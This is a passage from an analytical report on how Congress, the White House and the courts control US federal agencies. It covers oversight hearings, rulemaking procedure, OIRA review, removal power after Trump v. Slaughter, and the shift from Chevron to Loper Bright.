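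Several committees may each leave oversight to the others, or they may want different things. Clinton and colleagues could locate the committees' views for 30 agencies, 25 of which had at least one overseeing committee on each side of them. The number of committees still predicted their influence, but how widely they disagreed did not. This favours the explanation that coordination is difficult, although 30 agencies are too few to settle it. It also matters for fire alarms, because extra committees give complainants more people to call but may make it harder for Congress to act on their complaints.

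The survey covers only one Congress, with a Democratic majority and a Republican president. Its outcome is the difference between ratings of White House and congressional influence, so it can rise because the White House gained influence or because Congress lost some. Executives may also misjudge influence, especially if they have come to agree with whoever supervises them.

### A test with a measurable result

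Ban and Hill chose to study improper payments by federal agencies, which almost everyone in Congress wants to reduce. These include payments to ineligible people and payments without the necessary documents, and they totaled $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Agencies estimate improper payments by auditing a sample of past payments, so Ban and Hill could compare the rates at agencies before and after their officials testified about the problem.

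After a hearing, improper payment rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and about 0.17 points a year for individual programmes. The average rate in 2021 was 5.9 percent, so eliminating improper payments at this speed would take decades. In one highway programme that made $697 million of improper payments in a year, a reduction of 0.2 points would have saved about $99 million.

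Reported rates rose slightly in the year of the hearing itself, at least for programmes. Ban and Hill think agencies were looking harder for mistakes, which is plausible because agencies do the measuring. A rise in recorded violations can therefore be a sign of better supervision.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ban and Hill compared average rates before and after hearings, without assuming a steady yearly decline, the later rates were about 1.5 points lower, a substantial improvement. When they used a method that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings, they found no substantial effect, though the estimate was imprecise. I take this as weak evidence that hearings help somewhat.

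Ban and Hill's study also concerns slack more than drift. Few officials want to pay the wrong person, so a hearing mostly pushes them to give more attention to a goal they already share with Congress. An agency that disagrees with Congress may not respond the same way. Because the threat of oversight exists whether or not a committee meets, Ban and Hill measure only the effect of one more hearing. Hearings would still appear to have no effect on the highly disciplined agency in the invented example.

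### How agencies adapt to procedure

Procedures raise a similar measurement problem because agencies choose how to use them. Rachel Potter studied thousands of federal rules and found that agencies speed up rulemaking while the president, Congress and the courts are friendly, and slow it down when they expect opposition. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought delay gave politicians time to learn about a policy before it took effect. In Potter's account, delay can also let an agency wait until the politicians who would object have left office.

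A legislature that dislikes a rule still gains something when the agency delays it, since the old policy lasts until the agency thinks it is safe to proceed. But if an agency spends four years on a rule, researchers can't tell from the time alone whether the procedures required that long or the agency was waiting for an election.

This complicates an old debate about whether procedure has made rulemaking too slow. In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that analysis requirements and demanding courts had "ossified" rulemaking. He expected agencies to avoid it and issue more guidance documents, which explain how an agency reads the law or intends to use its powers. Guidance needs no comment period and is not supposed to be binding, but a company that depends on an agency's approval may be unwise to ignore it.

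Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim that procedures delay rules in a 2010 study of federal rulemaking. They found that procedural requirements did not seriously interfere with agencies' ability to issue rules, and that under some conditions agencies subject to them finished sooner. They reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in a later study of the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. In a 2010 study of guidance, Connor Raso found little sign that agencies often used it to avoid notice and comment.

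These results count against the claim that procedure has paralysed government as a whole, but they don't show that it is harmless everywhere. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that OSHA's significant standards since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average to issue, and that one had taken 19 years. The Interior Department issues many routine rules, such as annual hunting seasons, which can make a sample's average short even if a few important rules take a decade.

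Studies of finished rules also leave out any rule that an agency never started because it expected too much work. Counts of guidance documents have a related weakness, because a document can replace a rule without anyone labelling it a substitute. The burden of a control, *k* in the substitution test, appears to be small for much routine rulemaking and may be large at agencies such as OSHA, so a legislature shouldn't rely on one average when deciding how much procedure to require.

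### Repealing rules without asking for comments

An agency can avoid the delay of notice and comment by invoking the "good cause" exception. On April 9, 2025, President Trump directed agencies in a memorandum to repeal rules that conflicted with any of ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*. He told them to skip notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed, arguing that keeping an unlawful rule in force is contrary to the public interest, which is one of the grounds for the exception.

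The argument for skipping the comment procedure works if the rule is plainly unlawful, because no comment could then justify keeping it. But usually the agency itself has decided that the rule is unlawful, and commenters might dispute that. A new administration can also use the argument to escape the protection that, according to McNollgast, New Deal Democrats hoped to get from the Administrative Procedure Act. They would have gained little if a hostile president could remove their rules by declaring them illegal and skipping the procedure.

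Agencies often skip the procedure. In Minovi's count, the science agencies skipped it for about 30 percent of their final rules in early 2025. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. The two counts cover different agencies, so they can't establish a trend. Which rules agencies exempt matters more than the share they exempt, because correcting a typing error and removing a safety requirement each count as one rule.

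Some agencies stopped short of a full exemption. In May 2025 the Energy Department issued a group of "direct final rules", which take effect on a set date unless the agency receives significant objections. The department received objections and postponed several of the rules. Outsiders could therefore still object, but they had to notice a rule that was already scheduled to take effect, without the usual proposal and explanation.

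Courts have long been wary of the exception. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must use the same procedures to repeal a rule as it used to issue it. The federal appeals court in Washington applied the same principle in 1982 when it held that energy regulators could not revoke a gas pricing rule without notice and comment.

In November 2025, the same appeals court considered a new emergency rule that restricted commercial driving licences for many immigrants. The Transportation Department had issued it without taking comments first. The court suspended the rule while the case continued, finding that the department had probably not followed the proper procedure and had not adequately explained how the rule would improve safety. The rule added a restriction, so the decision did not test the memorandum's theory that a rule's illegality is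 itself good cause for repealing it.

Even a successful challenge usually only delays a policy. The agency can take comments and then adopt the same policy, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with a better explanation after *Chenery*.

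## White House review and cost-benefit analysis

Congress or the courts imposed most of the procedures described so far, but presidents created White House review, which OIRA carries out, by executive order. For a legislature deciding how much discretion to grant, it matters whether this review makes an agency more faithful to the statute or only more obedient to the president.

### From submission to clearance

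According to the Congressional Research Service, a rule is "significant" and needs review if it would have a large economic effect, conflict with another agency's work, change the budgetary impact of benefits, grants or fees, or raise new legal or policy issues. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) puts the economic threshold at $100 million a year, though a rule that would materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or the environment also qualifies. Because the new issues can arise from the president's own priorities, OIRA can review almost any rule it wants to.

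OIRA has up to 90 days to review the draft of a proposed rule, and up to 90 more for the draft of the final rule. It usually consults other White House offices and agencies, and it meets with outsiders who ask to discuss the draft. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) describes a Food and Drug Administration rule to end exemptions that let seven inhaled medicines use ozone-depleting substances. After the comment period, the agency sent OIRA a draft of the final rule. Several pharmaceutical groups then lobbied OIRA, but no public interest group did. One of the pharmaceutical groups gave officials a document asking for a later effective date for a widely used asthma drug, and the published rule gave that drug an extra year.

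OIRA can clear a draft rule or return it for "further consideration". Wiseman (2009), in *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies*, reports that OIRA ultimately returns fewer than 3 percent of rules, because agencies usually revise or withdraw a draft that OIRA objects to.

According to the Mercatus Center, a thorough cost-benefit analysis identifies the problem, considers several solutions, and assesses the benefits and costs of each. Suppose the agency had analysed the inhaler rule this way. The numbers here are invented and are in millions of dollars.

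| Option | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the exemption | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End it on the planned date | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| End it a year later | 230 | 100 | 130 |

If the agency had compared its preferred date only with doing nothing, the rule would have passed. Adding the third option shows that waiting is better, perhaps because patients need time to switch medicines. But a company that wanted another year of sales would ask for the same delay, so the change alone can't show whether OIRA was improving the rule or doing the company a favour.

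About 82 percent of the final rules that Haeder and Yackee studied were not economically significant and needed no formal analysis.

### The executive orders

White House review began before OIRA existed. President Nixon started a programme in the White House budget office in the early 1970s, and Presidents Ford and Carter kept versions of it. Revesz (2024) notes that, for some rules, agencies already had to compare the costs and benefits of each alternative and explain their choice.

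In 1980 Congress created OIRA to reduce government paperwork. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered it to review rules as well, and it was soon reviewing more than 2,000 a year. Critics complained that business groups were influencing these reviews in private. President Clinton's 1993 order limited review to significant rules and required OIRA to keep a public log of its meetings with outsiders.

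Both orders exempted independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) until President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025. Reg Report's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025) quotes Trump's order, which covers "so-called independent agencies" and leaves out only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC, SEC and other independent federal agencies must clear regulations*, the White House justified the change by saying that these agencies had issued expensive rules without review by an elected president.

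Congress has mostly left the system alone. After disputes with the Reagan administration over regulation, however, it began requiring Senate confirmation for OIRA's head in 1986.

### A second opinion or the president's instrument

Supporters often describe review as a check on quality. President Obama called it a "dispassionate and analytical second opinion", as quoted in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget Report*. An agency focused on clean air may underestimate the costs to industry or overlook another agency's programme, and reviewers with broader responsibilities may notice. The Mercatus Center cites research suggesting that OIRA's reviews improve agencies' analysis.

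Others see review mainly as a way for presidents to get the policies they want, which can also be a reason to defend it. Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) argues that presidential control makes agencies more responsive to the public and the regulatory process more energetic and competent. Among the critics Haeder and Yackee cite, Stuart Shapiro argues that political considerations almost always outweigh analysis when the two conflict, and Thomas McGarity argues that the complexity of cost-benefit analysis can hide political choices.

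Wiseman describes how safety officials tried to prevent dust explosions in grain elevators in the 1980s, after a National Academy of Sciences study found that nearly 80 percent of US elevators were at risk. After long delays and negotiations with OIRA, the final rule exempted more than 90 percent of operating elevators from its dust controls. Much of this account comes from a trade union witness at a Senate hearing. The controls may also have cost more than they were worth at the exempted elevators.

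A check on quality mostly addresses slack, so Congress should welcome it. Presidential direction can correct an agency's drift, but it can also replace that drift with the president's own. Wiseman cites work by O'Connor and Heinzerling on cases where OIRA led the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to issue rules that departed from what Congress intended.

### How Congress could gain from a president's review

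Wiseman asks why Congress would delegate to an agency if a president with different aims can change the result. In his model, neither Congress nor the president knows in advance which policies voters will care about, and OIRA intervenes only if the president turns out to care. The agency expects this and adjusts its proposal to offset OIRA's changes.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows the effect. The president's ideal strictness for a standard is 0, the agency's is 5 and Congress's is 6. Without review, the agency chooses 5. With review, there is a 50% chance that the president cares about the proposal, in which case OIRA halves its strictness. If the agency minimizes the expected squared distance between the final standard and 5, it proposes 6. The final standard is then 3 if the president cares and 6 if he doesn't.

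The president gains 2 units on the subjects he cares about. Congress gains 1 unit when he ignores a subject and loses 2 when he intervenes, so it gains overall if he intervenes on fewer than a third of the subjects that matter to Congress. The agency loses, since it got exactly what it wanted without review.

Suppose instead that Congress's ideal is 3, closer to the president's. Without review, policy ends up 2 away from that ideal. With review, policy matches the ideal when OIRA intervenes and ends up 3 away when it doesn't, so Congress does better on average if OIRA intervenes on more than a third of the subjects Congress cares about. Wiseman finds that both branches are more likely to gain from review when Congress is relatively close to the president and far from the agency.

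The model explains why Congress might tolerate OIRA, but it doesn't show that Congress does so for this reason. Other political scientists think Congress would prefer to abolish OIRA but its members can't agree on how.

### Which rules change during review

OIRA's own records are a poor measure of its influence. Wiseman reports that fewer than 10 percent of rules changed after OIRA's intervention in 1981, while nearly 70 percent changed or were withdrawn in 2001. But a corrected comma counts as a change in those records. The 1993 order also removed thousands of minor rules from review, which would raise the percentage even if OIRA treated important rules the same as before.

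Haeder and Yackee instead compared the text that agencies sent to OIRA with the text they later published. Their data cover 1,526 final rules from January 2005 to June 2011, and outsiders lobbied OIRA on only 126 of them. In the lobbied rules, the median change was 11 percent of the text and the average was 18 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more.

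They conclude that lobbying by business alone makes changes more likely and that lobbying by public interest groups alone does not, but their estimates support a weaker claim. A meeting with only public interest groups was associated with about 5 points more change, twice the industry figure, though the estimate is so imprecise that the real effect could be zero. The data don't show that OIRA gives more weight to an industry meeting than to a public interest one. Business may still have more influence overall if it asks for more meetings.

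The study also doesn't measure whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. Lobbyists may choose rules that OIRA already wants to change. Haeder and Yackee adjust for this but describe their result as an association that may not be causal. Lobbying can also help groups other than business. When the Social Security Administration tried to take hearing scheduling away from its judges, the judges' union lobbied OIRA, and the compulsory programme became a three-year pilot.

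This lobbying is in effect a fire alarm for the White House. The president can learn from it that an agency has angered a group he cares about, whether or not the agency has departed from its statute.

### Delay, staffing and avoidance

OIRA had the equivalent of 90 full-time employees in 1981, 43 in 2015 and 55 in 2023. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) analysed more than 22,000 reviews and found that they took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. Politics also affected how long reviews took, but a shortage of staff made it harder for the president to speed up even the rules he wanted most. A small staff therefore makes review less useful both as a second opinion on agencies' rules and as a way for the president to control them.

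The two causes of delay can be hard to separate. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013) summarises a report for ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure. Reviews took 79 days on average in 2012 and 140 in early 2013. Agency employees mostly blamed reluctance to issue costly or controversial rules in an election year, but also cited reduced staff and OIRA's hesitation to return rules, since returning a rule requires a public explanation.

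Agencies might respond to tough review by giving up on large rules or by splitting them into small ones that OIRA is less likely to examine. *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance" in the Agencies?* (Acs and Cameron 2013) looked for both responses in 25 agencies between 1995 and 2010. A new president changes the leadership of OIRA and the agencies together, so it is hard to tell which change affects the number of rules. Including seven independent commissions, which got new appointees but no OIRA review, helped separate the two effects.

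Under President George W. Bush, OIRA concentrated its reviews on agencies with liberal missions, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Acs and Cameron found no evidence that heavier review reduced the number of large rules, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction. Heavily reviewed agencies did start more small rules, which could mean they were splitting large ones to avoid review, but the evidence for this is weak without a clear fall in large rules. Counting rules also misses changes in their content. If an agency expecting review cut the cost of a rule from $500 million to $300 million, the count would stay the same.

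The 2025 order extended White House review to the commissions, so they can no longer serve as an unreviewed comparison group. Researchers could compare the commissions before and after the order, but the president gained the power to dismiss their members at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.

### Agency structure after *Trump v. Slaughter*

White House review depends partly on the president's power to dismiss an agency head who ignores OIRA. For decades, presidents generally needed cause, such as neglect of duty, to dismiss a member of an independent commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided June 29, 2026, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who wield it must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will.

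According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated making binding rules, deciding cases and suing on behalf of the United States as executive power. The decision directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but similar removal protections at dozens of other boards are now unlikely to survive. The Court didn't decide whether the president may also directly dismiss lower officials whom agency heads appoint. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justice Kagan joined, wrote that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice. Kagan's earlier article praised presidential control as a policy, which is consistent with believing that Congress may limit it.

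The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow because the Court faulted the administration for not letting Lisa Cook argue her case.

Congress had often given wide discretion to commissions whose members were protected from dismissal, to keep that discretion from the president. In the earlier example, the two chambers and the president agreed on a standard of 5, although the president wanted 9. A president who can dismiss the commissioners can press them to adopt 9 and veto any bill that restores 5. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection. Gorsuch added that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back,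 so the broad grants remain without the protection that made them acceptable.

Congress can still set general procedural rules for agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such rules, and it suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Many commissions must include members of both parties, so a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win a vote from the other party. A president could get around this by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, unless the rule counted vacant seats as well as filled ones. The Senate could also refuse to confirm new members until a commission lacked a quorum. These measures can block a policy, but they can't make a commission carry out the one Congress wanted.

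Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, predicts in KPCW's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* that policy will swing more widely between administrations as presidents of both parties use the new power.

### Review in late 2026

Independent commissions now go through a White House review process that was not designed for them. Commissions traditionally debate a proposal in public before voting on it, but under the budget office's April 2025 guidance, commissioners may not publicly discuss a proposed rule until the White House approves it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Outsiders therefore lose early notice of proposals, although they still get the usual comment period. Each independent agency must also appoint a regulatory policy officer, generally a political appointee. A law professor quoted in Communications Daily's *Path for FCC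 in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025) doubts that OIRA's informal methods fit agencies with such structured procedures.

In May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. It completed 450 reviews across all agencies that year. OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026) lists pending rules from the SEC and three other financial regulators. OIRA also lists a joint policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department, so its review extends beyond rules. ThinkAdvisor's *White House Review of SEC Rules Draws Mixed Reactions* (September 2026) reported that five SEC rules were awaiting clearance and quoted a financial planner who thought the extra step could slow the agency down.

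The Federal Reserve's position is unusual. Its governors have kept their protection against dismissal, but they must still submit significant banking rules to OIRA.

The administration's other demands fit the view of review as a presidential instrument better than the view of it as a check on quality. Another Trump order requires ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one, so an agency whose rule costs $100 million and brings $300 million in benefits must still find ten rules or other requirements to cut. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, from Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that supports the policy, reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in 2025, with net cost savings of about $212 billion. A cost-benefit analysis would also have to subtract any benefits the public lost, such as harm the old rules had prevented.

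## Court deference before and after Loper Bright

A president who wants an agency to change policy can often have it reinterpret an existing statute instead of seeking a new one. Whether that works depends on who decides what an unclear statute means. From 1984 to 2024 it was largely the agency, and since then it has been the courts.

### Chevron and the bubble

The dispute behind *Chevron* arose from the 1977 clean air law. In areas that did not meet the national air quality limits, a company needed a permit, with strict conditions, before it built or altered a "major stationary source" of pollution. Congress did not say whether a source was a whole plant or each piece of equipment. If each piece of equipment was a source, a company replacing one old boiler in a large factory could need a permit for the new one. If the whole factory was the source, the company needed no permit as long as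 total emissions did not rise, as though a bubble enclosed the site.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency required a permit if emissions rose significantly from either a plant or one of its components. The next year, under a new president, it let states count only the plant's total emissions, an approach known as the bubble. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued and won in an appeals court, which thought the bubble unsuitable for a programme meant to improve the air. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984).

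Under *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the agency had to obey. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. In *Chevron* itself, the justices found that Congress had not settled what a source was and that the bubble was a reasonable compromise between cleaner air and economic growth. They accepted the agency's recent change of interpretation because they thought an agency should keep reconsidering its policies.

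In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court suggested three reasons why Congress might have left the question open. Congress may have wanted the agency's experts to decide, it may not have thought of the question, or the two sides may have failed to agree and accepted the risk of how the agency would decide. The Court said the reason made no difference to a court, but it matters a great deal to a theory of delegation, because Congress chose to grant discretion only in the first case. By treating all three cases alike, *Chevron* gave agencies discretion that perhaps nobody in Congress meant them to have.

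### Loper Bright and the herring boats

*Loper Bright* began with a rule that could make owners of Atlantic herring boats pay for onboard observers who collect data on the catch. The National Marine Fisheries Service estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's yearly returns by up to 20 percent. The fisheries statute lets the agency put observers on boats and names three groups of vessels that must pay for them, but it doesn't specify whether herring boats must. An appeals court found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency.

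In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* without deciding whether the fishing vessel owners who sued had to pay for onboard observers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts, not agencies, to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must therefore use independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute. Unclear wording does not by itself show that Congress wanted the agency to choose its meaning.

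Judges may still learn from an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the weight they give it depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has been consistent. Under this approach, known as Skidmore respect, a judge may reject a reading that doesn't persuade her.

A court may also conclude that the best reading of a statute gives the agency discretion. Congress can grant discretion by letting an agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". For example, wage law exempts certain paid companions of elderly people and lets the labor secretary define who they are. The court then finds the limits of the grant and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them, much as in the review of agencies' explanations described earlier. Judges also still defer to agencies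 on facts and policy choices.

### What a legislature should write

Under *Chevron*, vague statutory language gave agencies broad discretion, so Congress had to settle a question in the text if it wanted to grant less. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have resolved the questions that vague language leaves open, unless Congress says that the agency has a choice.

In the report's opening pollution example, the right limit is equally likely to be 4 or 8 units, and the agency wants a limit 3 units lower than Congress does. Suppose Congress writes a phrase that a reader could reasonably take to allow any limit from 4 to 8. A real court would choose between meanings rather than numbers, but the effect is similar.

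| How the phrase is read | Limit when 4 is right | Limit when 8 is right | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepts any limit from 4 to 8 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| The court decides that the phrase means 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| The phrase is vaguer, and the court accepts any limit from 2 to 10 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

Deference serves Congress well if the reasonable readings of a statute cover roughly the policies Congress might want. Those readings then work like the ranges of permitted choices in the formal models. If they extend far beyond those policies, Congress does better with a judge who picks one meaning.

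After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still get the result in the first row by expressly authorising the agency to choose a limit between 4 and 8. The authorisation takes one sentence, but legislators who chose vague words to hide a disagreement may be unable to agree on it. Statutes passed between 1984 and 2024 are harder to fix, because if Congress relied on *Chevron* to give an agency discretion, it has to pass a new statute to restore that discretion.

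A court's reading of a statute also lasts longer than an agency's. This protects a legislative bargain from later presidents, but it prevents the agency from adopting another reading when circumstances change. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* describes the result as a race to the courthouse to lock in one meaning.

The justices in *Chevron* thought it proper for agencies to follow the views of the current president, who answers to voters. A Congress that disagrees with the president would call this drift. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, deferring to an independent commission would also mean deferring largely to the president, so such a Congress has more reason to prefer that judges interpret its statutes. But judges have policy views too, and nobody has measured whether their readings or the agencies' come closer to what Congress wanted.

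### How often agencies won under Chevron

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent of them overall. They upheld 77.4 percent when they applied *Chevron* and 53.6 percent when they didn't. In the cases decided without *Chevron*, agencies won 56 percent of the time under *Skidmore* and 38.5 percent when judges decided the question without deference.

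Agencies won most of their *Chevron* victories at the second step. Courts decided 30 percent of the *Chevron* cases at the first step, and agencies won 39 percent of those. In the other 70 percent, the court found the statute unclear and went on to the second step, where agencies won 93.8 percent.

The 25-point gap probably overstates the effect of deference. Judges decided whether *Chevron* applied, and those who already favored the agency's reading may have been more willing to apply it. Courts also applied it to 92 percent of readings issued through notice and comment but only 45 percent of informal ones, and agencies probably prepare the former more carefully. The sample excludes unpublished opinions and those that don't cite *Chevron*.

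The gap was much smaller at the Supreme Court. Barnett and Walker cite William Eskridge and Lauren Baer's finding that, from 1984 to 2006, agencies won 76.2 percent of the Court's cases under *Chevron*, 73.5 percent under *Skidmore* and 66 percent without deference. Barnett and Walker suggest that *Chevron* mattered more as a way for the Supreme Court to supervise lower courts than as a constraint on the justices.

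### The first fourteen months after Loper Bright

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation, published the most detailed early count. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) found 91 lower-court decisions that applied some part of *Loper Bright* in the first 14 months after the ruling. They counted a decision as a win for the agency if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 57 percent of the time.

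| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of unclear words | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Agencies still nearly always win once a court finds that they have discretion, as they did at *Chevron*'s second step, but courts now make this finding much less often. Under *Chevron*, about half of the readings in Barnett and Walker's sample reached the second step, while courts found discretion in about a fifth of the cases here. *Skidmore* respect made little difference. Courts used some element of it in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won eight of those.

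Goodwin and Holm compare their 57 percent with Barnett and Walker's 77.4 percent, which covers only cases in which courts applied *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker's 71 percent for their whole sample is a fairer baseline, so the fall is about 14 points, not 20. With only 91 cases, chance alone could move the 57 percent by about ten points either way.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) criticizes the report from the other side. The Foundation is an advocacy group that welcomed the end of *Chevron*, and Ryan Mulvey, who wrote the response, was one of the boat owners' lawyers in *Loper Bright*. He objects that *Loper Bright* contains no separate step for deciding whether a statute is clear, since judges must find the best reading in every case. If he is right, the second and fourth rows of the table should be combined, which gives agencies 31 wins in 68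 cases, or 46 percent.

Mulvey also thinks the fall in agencies' success shows that *Chevron* had encouraged them to exceed their powers. That doesn't follow, because agencies would also win less often if judges had started rejecting readings that Congress would have accepted. In a follow-up, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* argues that judges can reach the result they prefer by calling a statute either clear or a grant of discretion, and that the pattern in 83 of the same cases suggests they do. It concedes that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

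Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer who works on tax cases, sees less change. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that she said on a conference panel in January 2026 that agencies were still winning about 60 percent of the time and that the rate was "pretty consistent". Her figure comes from a panel remark, not a published study, but it almost matches Goodwin and Holm's. The disagreement is about the baseline. Sixty percent is clearly lower than the earlier 71 percent, but slightly higher than the 53.6 percent that agencies won without deference before *Loper Bright*.

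### Why the two win rates are not directly comparable

Agencies and challengers respond to what they expect courts to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts uphold 90 percent of agencies' modest readings of their statutes and 60 percent of their bold ones under deference. Without deference, courts uphold 80 percent of the modest readings and 30 percent of the bold ones.

| Situation | Modest readings in court | Bold readings in court | Share upheld |
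|---|---|---|---|
| With deference | 50 | 50 | 75% |
| Without deference, same cases | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| Without deference, agencies write more cautious rules | 90 | 10 | 75% |
| Without deference, the government stops defending 40 bold rules | 50 | 10 | 72% |

The win rate in the third row is the same as under deference, although the new doctrine has greatly changed what agencies write.

The second row may roughly describe the first 14 months, because agencies probably wrote many of the rules in those cases while they still expected deference. If so, the win rate should recover as newer rules reach the courts. Agencies have already begun to write rules differently. Shamik Trivedi, a Treasury lawyer on the same panel as Clayton, said that the department now explains its legal authority at the start of a rule. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over tests that a single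 laboratory develops and uses. It defended the claim as the best reading of its statute rather than as an expert judgment, but a district judge struck down the rule.

The outcome in the fourth row has also occurred. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* reports that the Trump administration did not appeal the laboratory-test decision and withdrew an appeal over a Biden-era rule against gender discrimination in health programmes. Cases that might have tested *Loper Bright* therefore ended early, as much because of the change of president as because of the new doctrine.

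Challengers have changed as well. Companies may now bring lawsuits they once thought hopeless, and if many of these cases are weak, agencies' win rate will rise. In the same term as *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the challenger, so a new company can challenge a rule that is decades old. Any effect of that decision on win rates would coincide with the effect of *Loper Bright*.

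### A longer record

In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz looked for changes in how often agencies won in court. He used language models trained on cases that legal experts had labelled by hand to analyse about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Courts became more deferential to agencies after 1937 and again after *Chevron*, but Stiglitz found no consistent sign that agencies won more often after either change.

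He recognises that agencies may have adopted bolder readings of statutes as courts became more deferential, which would hide a real effect. He adjusts for changes in the judiciary and calculates best and worst cases for what he can't measure, but accepts that some doubt may never go away. His results are therefore better evidence about agencies' chances in court than about how much freedom they had. They count against the prediction that agencies will now lose most of their cases, but are much weaker evidence on whether agencies will regulate more timidly.

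Stiglitz thinks judges' workload affects deference more than doctrine does. He argues that courts lack the time to examine most disputes from scratch, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the formal standard, and that in the few cases judges care about, any doctrine is flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. He cites Thomas Merrill's finding that Justice Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft *Chevron* opinion, perhaps from relief that he could stop thinking about it. If Stiglitz is right, Congress could influence how closely courts check agencies by funding more judges and clerks.

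The majority in *Loper Bright* also objected that *Chevron* let agencies change their readings of statutes whenever they liked. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested this claim using rules that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld at *Chevron*'s second step between 2004 and 2024. Agencies often amended these rules to correct errors or deal with new facts, but they rarely reversed the reading that the court had upheld. Famous reversals, such as those over whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, were exceptions.

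Agencies had reason to be careful about changing how they read a statute, because courts were less willing to accept a changed reading. In Barnett and Walker's sample, agencies won 87.6 percent of *Chevron* cases when their reading was long-standing and 65.6 percent when it contradicted an earlier one. This suggests that a legislature that wrote a vague statute under *Chevron* exposed its policies to later presidents less than the justices assumed.

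But Bressman and Stack studied only rules that had survived a challenge in one court, and agencies may have reversed other readings more freely. The health department, for instance, has repeatedly changed its position on whether family planning clinics with federal grants may refer patients for abortions. The Supreme Court upheld a ban in 1991 because the statute was unclear. The department later required referrals, banned them again in 2019 and required them again in 2021.

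*Loper Bright* makes such changes harder but doesn't settle which version of a rule survives. The justices said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions still stand, including the one on the bubble, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule them. As Mulvey notes, courts disagree about whether this protects only the rule that a court upheld or also the reading of the statute behind it. In the dispute over the 2021 referral rule, a federal appeals court treated its own earlier decision as binding and added that the rule was consistent with the best reading of the statute.

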